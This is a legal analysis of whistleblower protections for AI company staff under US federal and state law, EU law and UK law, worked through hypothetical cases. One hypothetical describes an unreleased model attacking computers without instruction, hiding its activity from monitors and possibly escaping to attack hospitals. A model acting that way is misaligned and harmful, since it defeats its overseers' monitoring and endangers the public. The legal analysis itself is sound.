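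The institute also doubts that a protected report would achieve much if the dangerous conduct were legal. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established that it is responsible for such risks. The company might therefore carry on as before, even if the employee kept her job. Still, the attorney general may pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, which could change the law or pressure the company.

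### State laws for every industry

Labor Code 1102.5 is California's general whistleblower law. It applies whether or not the report was part of the employee's duties, so it protects people whose job is to find problems. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that it also protects an employee who reports a violation the recipient already knew about. A safety researcher therefore keeps her protection even if her manager had already heard the same complaint from someone else.

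Section 1102.5 divides the burden of proof in the same way as SB 53. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) cites another California law, under which courts presume retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence. Section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, but not those who refuse to help with a project that is dangerous but legal.

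SB 53 made this older law much more useful to AI staff. Large developers must now by law follow the framework they publish under SB 53, so any of their employees in California can report a breach.

New York Labor Law 740 goes further because it covers dangers as well as violations. Since an amendment took effect in January 2022, it has also protected former employees and individual contractors. It has no threshold for deaths or property damage. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a risk of significant harm to even one person can be enough.

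Unlike California's laws, the New York law requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body. This gives the company a chance to fix the problem, but also to prepare its defence. She can skip this step in some cases, for example if she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious or that her supervisor would destroy evidence. She has two years to sue, and a court can award punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful, malicious or wanton. Many AI developers have offices in New York, but the law is of little use to their staff in San Francisco.

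### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting fraud destroyed the energy company Enron. The Act protects employees who report fraud against shareholders, breaches of SEC rules, or mail, wire or bank fraud. It applies to staff of listed companies, such as Meta and Google's parent Alphabet. It will cover Anthropic's staff once the company's share offering goes ahead, but it generally won't cover OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI also lists.

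An employee must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days of the retaliation, and can go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days of the complaint. She must show that her report contributed to her employer's decision to act against her, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that she does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. If she shows that the report contributed, the employer must prove that it would have acted the same way without it.

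The Act's early history shows how much the definition of an employee matters. Gitau and colleagues cite two senators' complaint that the Department of Labor had read the law so narrowly that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed. In many of them, the employee had worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

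The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers private companies too. It offers a larger remedy, twice the employee's lost pay, and lets her go directly to federal court. But in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells her manager about a securities violation, and loses her job before she contacts the SEC, has no claim under Dodd-Frank. If her company is listed, she could still bring a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley.

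### An engineer and a dangerous model

Suppose an engineer in California tests models for a private developer. In her tests, an unreleased model attacks computers it was not told to attack and hides its activity from the company's monitors. She thinks it could escape and shut down several hospitals in one attack, killing more than 50 people. The company has followed its framework, misled nobody and broken no other law. It plans to keep using the model internally. She writes to California's attorney general, and the company fires her a month later.

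She has a good claim under SB 53. Her job is to assess this kind of risk, her test logs give her reasonable cause, and the attorney general is a permitted recipient. The claim would be much weaker if she feared that criminals would direct the model to attack hospitals, because the Act covers cyberattacks only when they happen without meaningful human oversight.

None of the other laws protects her in California. Section 1102.5 doesn't apply because the company has broken no law. Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank don't apply because nobody has deceived investors.

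If she worked in the company's New York office, Labor Law 740 would probably protect her, even if her fear was about criminals. But she should have tried to tell her supervisor before writing to a government agency, unless one of the exceptions applied. In a state with neither kind of law, she might have no protection. Sayidali and colleagues note that most states protect only reports of legal violations.

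**Her job is not risk assessment.** Suppose instead that the engineer maintains the company's billing software and sees the test logs by accident. She is probably not a covered employee, so neither California law would protect her for reporting a danger that breaks no law. If she told a colleague on the safety team, SB 53 would protect the colleague for reporting it to the attorney general, but would not protect her for telling the colleague. Her job would make no difference in New York.

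If the company had broken its framework, for example by switching off monitoring that the framework required during internal use, both the tester and the billing engineer could report this to a manager or the attorney general. The billing engineer would rely on section 1102.5. In New York, the RAISE Act will create a similar duty from January 2027, so employees there will be able to report a breach as a violation of state law. If the company had also told investors that the monitoring was on, an employee who reported that false statement to the SEC could have an additional claim under Dodd-Frank.

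Both engineers would need to check which document the company had violated. If it was only a voluntary policy, like those OpenAI and Anthropic keep alongside their SB 53 frameworks, the company might not have broken the law.

**She tells a journalist.** None of the five laws protects a report to the press. Boeing fired two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weak controls over the company's financial reporting, and in 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect leaks to the media. If the tester had written to the attorney general before speaking to a reporter, she could still argue that the company fired her for the letter. If the company answered that it fired her for the leak, it would have to prove that by clear and convincing evidence.

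**She tells an outside evaluator.** An evaluator is not a government agency or her manager, so none of the five laws clearly protects this report either. This could matter to Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who say OpenAI fired them over their contact with outside safety organisations. That contact was not in itself a protected disclosure. Either man would have a stronger claim if he had also raised a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 with his managers, and could show that doing so contributed to his dismissal.

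### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in Congress would protect the engineer in every state. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, numbered S. 1792, comes from the Republican Chuck Grassley, the Democrat Chris Coons and four other senators. It covers current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job, and lets them report:

- a violation of federal law related to AI;
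- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

They could report to a federal regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The security provision would cover warnings like the memo Leopold Aschenbrenner says he sent to OpenAI's board.

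The danger standard comes from the law that protects federal employees. In 2010 a federal appeals court applied it to a police chief who had warned that too few officers were guarding Washington's parks. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. An AI researcher who warned that some future model might be dangerous would probably fail this test, while the tester with logs of a model attacking other computers would have a much better chance of meeting it.

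Supporters of the bill argue that a law limited to illegal conduct misses many of the most important warnings. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Senate Judiciary Committee) quotes a letter in which they say past disclosures were "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal". The sponsors add in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025) that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage AI staff from going to the government.

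An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department reached no decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. She could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

The bill gives a whistleblower six years or more to go to court, which Gitau and colleagues list among its strengths, but she might have only 90 days to start the process. She can't sue until she has complained to the Department of Labor, and the bill adopts the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law that sets a 90-day deadline for that complaint. Congress could remove the doubt by writing a longer deadline into the bill.

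### The gaps critics see

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and that an employer could defend itself by citing even a cosmetic response.

That somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill protects an employee who *reasonably believes* that the company failed to respond. But the phrase could leave an employee unprotected when she first raises a danger. If the tester tells her manager about the model on the day she discovers the danger, the company hasn't yet had a chance to respond, so it might argue that she reported no failure. Deleting the phrase would protect her from the start.

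Critics have also proposed several additions:

- **Equity.** The bill doubles lost pay but doesn't mention shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Courts disagree about whether lost unvested shares count as lost pay.
- **Confidentiality agreements.** The bill stops a company from using a contract to remove an employee's rights, but does not forbid the company to write a misleading contract. Sayidali and colleagues want a ban like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, because a clause that no court would enforce can still frighten someone who doesn't know that.
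- **Outside evaluators.** A researcher employed by an evaluation organisation generally doesn't work for the developer, so the bill doesn't stop the developer from cutting off access after an unwelcome finding.
- **Visas.** Many AI researchers can stay in the United States only while an employer sponsors them. Gitau and colleagues want retaliation to include withdrawing that sponsorship, and want temporary permission to work for people who complain.
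- **Quick relief.** The bill doesn't expressly let a judge restore an employee to her job while the case continues, as SB 53 does.
- **Fines.** A company that loses would compensate the employee but pay no penalty to the government. Gitau and colleagues propose up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation.

The same critics want to protect some public disclosures when other channels have failed, would be futile, or are too slow for an imminent and serious danger. Federal employees already have similar protection, although the critics call the idea unprecedented in the United States. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from some overnight flights.

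Extending that protection to employees of AI companies would be the riskiest of these proposals. A regulator can keep a dangerous test result secret, but nobody can once a newspaper has published it. Congress could reduce the risk by protecting only the disclosure of facts needed to warn people. An employee would then be protected for saying that a model had escaped its controls, but not for publishing its weights or explaining how to make a pathogen.

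The bill could also be too broad. It defines artificial intelligence loosely enough to include many ordinary uses of machine learning, and it applies to almost any employer. A bank clerk who reported that lending software broke a federal rule could use it just as a frontier researcher could. There may be good reasons to protect the clerk, but employers can fairly object that the law would be much wider than one would expect from the debate about catastrophic risk.

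### Where the federal bills stood in December 2026

Congress had not passed S. 1792 as a standalone bill. Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and as of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial tracker, showed no action after the bill's referral to a Senate committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

S. 1792 had its best chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to that bill. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covered them.

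The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) did not mention AI whistleblowers in its 8 December announcement of the defence bill's negotiated text. Congress still had to approve the text, and the amendment can protect whistleblowers only if the final law includes it.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its whistleblower section copies most of S. 1792, including the remedies and the ban on forced arbitration, but leaves out the provision on stolen technology and changes the danger standard.

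The draft directly protects reports of violations of federal law. It covers dangers only by referring to the law for federal employees, which protects reports of a substantial and specific danger. A company could argue that a disclosure by its own staff isn't a disclosure "under" a law written for civil servants. A court might reject that argument, since the reference would otherwise have almost no effect. S. 1792 avoids the dispute by stating the standard in its own text.

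On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a narrower bill based on the draft. The bill would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and hire outside auditors, but none of the nine sections described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) protects whistleblowers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the same day, and lists no later action as of September.

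### What preemption would remove

Both House proposals would also preempt (override) some state laws. The sponsors want one national standard for developers instead of differing state rules. Trahan says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that a single standard can protect the public without slowing innovation. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI. He likes that it relies on licensed outside organisations to judge a developer's safety framework, so Congress would not have to write technical standards into law.

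Both 2026 preemption proposals would keep state laws that apply generally, so California Labor Code 1102.5 and New York Labor Law 740 should survive. SB 53's protections are at more risk. Transparency International's coalition argued in December 2025, before either proposal appeared, that preemption would "strip all these protections away", which is too broad a description of the 2026 texts.

The June draft would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could override the frontier AI laws of three states, including California. A court would probably find that SB 53's framework duties regulate development. SB 53's whistleblower section is harder to classify, because it regulates how developers treat their employees. The preemption would have expired after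 three years unless Congress renewed it, but the draft's own whistleblower section had no expiry date.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names SB 53 as a target. But the bill's text covers disclosures and reports by a developer, whereas SB 53's ban on retaliation protects reports by an employee. On the wording alone, that ban has a good chance of surviving.

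Even if SB 53's whistleblower protection survived, it would cover less, because an employee couldn't report a breach of SB 53's framework duties if federal law made them unenforceable. She could report a breach of the new federal duties under section 1102.5, which covers federal as well as state law. But an employee in a state without a similar law would have only the protections that already exist, because the FRONTIER Act adds none.

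The tester who reported a danger that broke no law would have the most to lose. If a court decided that federal law overrode all of SB 53, she would lose her only protection in California, and the FRONTIER Act would not replace it. The June draft might have protected her, depending on how a court read its reference to the law for federal employees.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also objects to the FRONTIER Act's timing. The group argues that the Act would preempt state laws immediately and with no expiry date, while the market for outside verification would take years to develop. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the Alliance for Secure AI raised a similar objection to the June draft. Its chief executive said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

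The FRONTIER Act does not meet that standard for whistleblowers. Congress could fix this by adding the protections in S. 1792 and stating that state whistleblower laws remain in force. Developers would still have one set of rules for frameworks, audits and incident reports, and the tester would keep her protection when Congress changed who regulates her employer.

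## Protection from retaliation in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European and British law can protect an AI employee who takes a safety concern to a journalist, which none of the main American laws does, but only under strict conditions. They also protect more kinds of worker than California law does.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that member states had to write into their own laws by December 2021. An employee who suffers retaliation normally relies on a national law, such as Ireland's or France's, rather than on the Directive itself.

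The Directive covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, volunteers and the staff of suppliers. It also covers former staff, and job applicants who learn of a breach while being recruited. A freelancer hired to attack a model would have the same rights as an employee under the Directive, but has no clear protection under California's whistleblower laws.

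The Directive protects people only if they report a breach of EU law in a listed area, such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy or network security. Conduct that defeats the purpose of those rules also counts, even if it follows their wording. The people reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the Directive covers it. The Directive would not protect a tester who reports a model that is dangerous but lawful.

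A company with 50 or more workers must run a confidential reporting channel. It must acknowledge a report within seven days and have an impartial person follow it up. Within three months, it must tell the employee what it has done or plans to do, and why. The employee can also go straight to a public authority, which has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

A whistleblower can go public if she has reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for AI insiders, suggest that an unanswered internal report may be enough, but the Directive's text requires a report to an authority as well. She can go public without reporting first if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also do so if reporting to the authority would risk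 retaliation or is unlikely to work, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

If she meets these conditions, her employer cannot use a confidentiality agreement or trade secrets law against her, provided she reasonably believed that she had to disclose the information to reveal the breach. This protection covers public disclosures as well as reports to authorities, but it does not excuse a separate crime, such as hacking into an executive's email to get the evidence.

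The Directive protects reports inside the company, reports to authorities and disclosures to the public. An AI researcher who confides in an outside evaluator such as METR has done none of these, so she may have no protection unless national law goes further.

In a retaliation case, the employee has to show that she made a covered report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal, a bad reference or a cancelled contract. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". Under SB 53, she would first have to show that her report probably contributed to the employer's decision.

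### Differences between national laws

Many member states were late in adopting the Directive. In March 2025 the EU's highest court fined five of them, including Germany, which had to pay €34 million. Every state now has a law, but Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 European Commission report that found weaknesses in several of these laws, including in the range of breaches covered and the protection against retaliation.

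Some countries go beyond the minimum. French law covers threats to the public interest, and Irish law covers danger to any person's health or safety, whether or not a company has broken EU law. German law covers crimes, some lesser offences and breaches of listed laws, so a German employee worried about a danger that breaks no law has weaker protection. States can also decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. A person who reports anonymously still has protection if the employer later identifies her.

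### How the AI Act connects to the Directive

A single sentence in the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, links the Act to the Directive, which "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation". Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. During that year, a developer's staff had no explicit protection for reporting breaches of those duties.

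Before August 2026, an employee's concern had to fall within one of the areas the Directive already covered. Poor protection of model weights might have counted as a breach of network security rules, and a leak of users' conversations as a breach of privacy law. A skipped test for biological risk would have been harder to place in any of those areas.

The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 87. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms that the general starting date also stayed the same. The amendments postponed most rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028. Until the postponed rules apply, a company cannot breach them, so an employee has no such breach to report.

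It is also unclear whether Article 87 covers a model that a company uses only internally, and Koivula and Koch leave the question open. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches the incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other organisations. An employee keeps her protection even if the Act turns out not to apply, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe that it did. The dispute among lawyers makes that belief easier to defend.

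### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving their names. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists contractors, shareholders and board members among those who can use the tool. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* distinguishes this anonymous channel from the complaints tool, which others can use.

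For its first eight months, the whistleblower tool offered confidentiality but did not guarantee protection from retaliation. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) noted at the launch that legal protection would start only in August 2026. People who report to EU bodies now have protection on the same terms as those who report to a national authority. Koivula and Koch still expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection. The AI Office cannot reinstate a dismissed whistleblower, who would have to go to a national court or tribunal.

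A report to the AI Office is more likely to lead to action than it was in 2025. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An insider who knows that her employer's answer was incomplete can now tell the office. The July amendments also put the office in charge of AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. For these systems, it can enter premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. This authority does not allow it to search a building in San Francisco, although it can demand documents.

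### What the Code of Practice asks

Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commit, in its safety and security chapter, to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code's examples of what would indicate such a culture include telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year, acting on internal reports, and not retaliating against workers who give authorities information they reasonably believe is true about systemic risks. Its examples of retaliation include dismissal, demotion, lawsuits and hostile working conditions.

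This is weaker than the March 2025 draft, which made non-retaliation a commitment of its own. In the final version, non-retaliation is one of several possible signs that a company has met a broader commitment. The Code still lets a worker report a systemic risk without identifying a breach of law, but she can't sue under the Code, and it applies only to companies that signed it.

### Whistleblowing law in the United Kingdom

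The UK left the EU before the Directive's deadline and never adopted it. Its own law dates from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996. As Irwin Mitchell's *How effective is the law at protecting whistleblowers?* (2025) explains, a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and shows a listed kind of wrongdoing:

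- a crime;
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- danger to anyone's health or safety;
- damage to the environment;
- sexual harassment, added in April 2026;
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

The wrongdoing can happen in any country, and the law broken can be foreign. The danger can be lawful, and it doesn't have to threaten 50 people, which SB 53 would require. The worker must believe that someone has been, is being or is "likely" to be endangered. In 2004 an appeal tribunal ruled that "likely" in the clause on legal obligations means more than a possibility. If a tribunal applied that reading to a model with a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the employer could argue that the danger was too remote. The worker could answer that a 2% chance of mass death already endangers people, whether or not the disaster happens. No tribunal appears to have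 decided this question for AI.

The conditions get stricter as the information moves further from the employer. A worker who tells her employer or her lawyer has to meet only the basic test. She can also tell a "prescribed person" (a regulator or other body on an official list) if she reasonably believes that the matter is within that body's listed responsibilities and that her information is substantially true.

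If she tells anyone else, including a journalist or an outside evaluator, she is protected only if she is also not acting for personal gain and the disclosure is reasonable in all the circumstances. She must also meet one of three conditions: she has already told her employer or a prescribed person, she reasonably expects to be punished for telling them, or no prescribed person covers the matter and she reasonably expects her employer to hide or destroy the evidence. These three conditions do not apply if the failure is exceptionally serious, but the disclosure must still be reasonable. A tribunal would consider whom she told and how much she revealed, so publishing a dangerous test result in full would be hard to defend.

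British law protects fewer people than the Directive. It covers employees, agency staff and some contractors, but generally not job applicants, volunteers or people who are genuinely self-employed. *Public Sector* (Dearden, 2026), a minister's answer to Parliament, explains that workers are protected from detriment, meaning bad treatment, and that employees are also protected from dismissal.

In the United Kingdom, the burden of proof depends on whether the claim is about detriment or dismissal. In a detriment claim, the employer must show why it acted, and the worker wins if her report materially influenced its decision. In a dismissal claim, the report must be the main reason, and an employee too new to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim must prove that reason herself. This is much harder than the EU test, which requires the employer to justify the dismissal. But a successful employee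 can recover her financial loss without a cap, and if she applies within seven days of dismissal, a tribunal can order the employer to keep paying her until the hearing.

An employer also can't avoid liability by hiding the real reason for a dismissal from the manager who carries it out. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled for a Royal Mail employee who had reported wrongdoing. Her manager then invented complaints about her performance, and another manager, who didn't know the real reason, dismissed her. But the law does not excuse everything an employee does to gather evidence. In 2006 the Court of Appeal rejected the claim of a teacher who had broken into his school's computer system to prove that it was insecure.

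### No regulator for AI

Britain has no regulator dedicated to AI, so an employee has to find a body with a different remit that also covers her concern. The Information Commissioner covers personal data, and the Financial Conduct Authority covers financial firms and markets. The Health and Safety Executive's listed responsibilities include some dangers to the public from people's work, which might cover a dangerous model, but it was set up for hazards such as machinery and chemicals. Members of Parliament are also on the list, but only for matters within another body's responsibilities.

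The UK government's AI Security Institute has the expertise to understand a report that a developer skipped an evaluation. But it is a research body with no power to punish developers, and a report to it gets the easier test for whistleblower protection only if ministers add the institute to the list of prescribed persons. Adding it would be a simple reform. Without powers to demand records, however, the institute might be able to do little with a well-founded report except ask the company about it.

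### Proposed reforms

The government has acknowledged to Parliament that the law "may not be operating as effectively as it should" (Dearden, 2026, *Disclosure of Information*). In July 2025 it published the Department for Business and Trade's *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain*, a study by the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Hill Dickinson's *Whistleblowing* (2025) summarises the study's main themes as a lack of trust, which discourages people from reporting inside their organisations, and a need for faster and fairer legal processes.

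The charity Protect (2025) argues that weak protection is also expensive. It estimates that failures to act on whistleblowers' concerns in three British scandals cost taxpayers at least £426 million. One was the Post Office affair, in which faulty software led to the prosecution of innocent branch managers. The estimate is stronger evidence for handling reports better than for any particular change to employment law, since a worker can have full protection and still be ignored.

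*Whistleblowing* (2026), a consultation by the UK's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, opened on 12 October 2026 and runs until 8 January 2027. It seeks views on how the present law works and how to reform it. It also proposes that the Serious Fraud Office pay people who report economic crime, wherever they live. An employee of an AI company might qualify for payment if the company had defrauded investors by misleading them about safety.

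### One skipped evaluation in London and Dublin

Suppose a California developer has subsidiaries in London and Dublin that each employ a safety researcher. Both learn that the company released a model in Europe without running the loss-of-control evaluation its safety framework promises.

| Whom she tells | In London | In Dublin |
|---|---|---|
| Her employer | Protected if she reasonably believes it broke a legal duty or is endangering people | Protected on a similar basis, and the employer must respond within three months |
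| Her own lawyer | Protected | Protected |
| A national authority | Protected if the matter fits the body's listed role | Protected, with a commissioner who can redirect the report |
| The EU's AI Office | Protected only under the stricter test | Protected if she reasonably believes the AI Act was broken |
| A journalist | Protected only under the stricter test | Protected if an authority failed to act, or in an emergency |

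Reporting a broken voluntary promise is not enough by itself to protect the researcher in either city. But the Dublin researcher has a good argument that, by skipping the evaluation, the company also broke its duty under the AI Act to evaluate the model. The London researcher can make the same argument, because British law also covers breaches of foreign law. If skipping the evaluation also exposed people to serious danger, either researcher could rely on that instead.

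The Dublin researcher could report to the AI Office and to Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner. Ireland had not yet named a specialist recipient for reports about AI when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, before August 2026. If her employer dismissed her, it would have to prove that it had a legitimate reason. Irish law allows compensation of up to five years' pay and makes retaliation a crime.

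The London researcher would be wise to report to her employer first, in writing. The legal test for protection is easiest to meet for that report, which also satisfies one of the conditions for protection if she later goes to someone else. She could send the same evidence to the AI Office from London, but the Directive would probably not protect her, because it depends on a working relationship under EU law. A British tribunal would treat the AI Office like any other outsider and ask whether telling it was reasonable. She would have a strong case if her employer had ignored her, since the office can act on the breach and would keep the details confidential.

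If the promise is in the framework that the California parent company published under SB 53, skipping the evaluation also broke California law. That gives both researchers another argument, because Irish and British law both cover breaches of foreign law. Neither could count on SB 53's ban on retaliation, however, because California's employment laws generally don't cover people who work abroad. Either could write to California's attorney general, but the researcher's protection would depend on the stricter tests in her own country's law.

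The parent also can't remove their rights by putting California law in their contracts, because both the Directive and the British Act override terms that would stop a protected disclosure. The Commission's position is that a subsidiary with 250 or more workers needs its own reporting channel, so a Dublin subsidiary of that size can't rely only on a hotline in San Francisco. Evidence is a harder problem, because if executives in California decided on the dismissal, their messages may be there too. This would hurt the Dublin researcher less, since her employer loses if it can't justify the dismissal.

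### Use of these routes so far

No public account describes an employee of a major AI developer reporting a broken safety promise through the AI Office's tool or to a British prescribed person. The Commission's page on the tool gives no count of reports, and an anonymous report might never become public. British regulators must publish yearly figures on the disclosures they receive, but a report about an AI model would be hard to identify from the total.

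The nearest public example is a whistleblowing complaint that staff at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, sent in August 2025 to the Charity Commission, a prescribed person for charities. The complaint was about the institute's leadership and use of public money, not a dangerous model. The staff had an obvious regulator to go to because their employer was a charity. A researcher at a commercial developer in London would still have to work out which regulator might take up a complaint.
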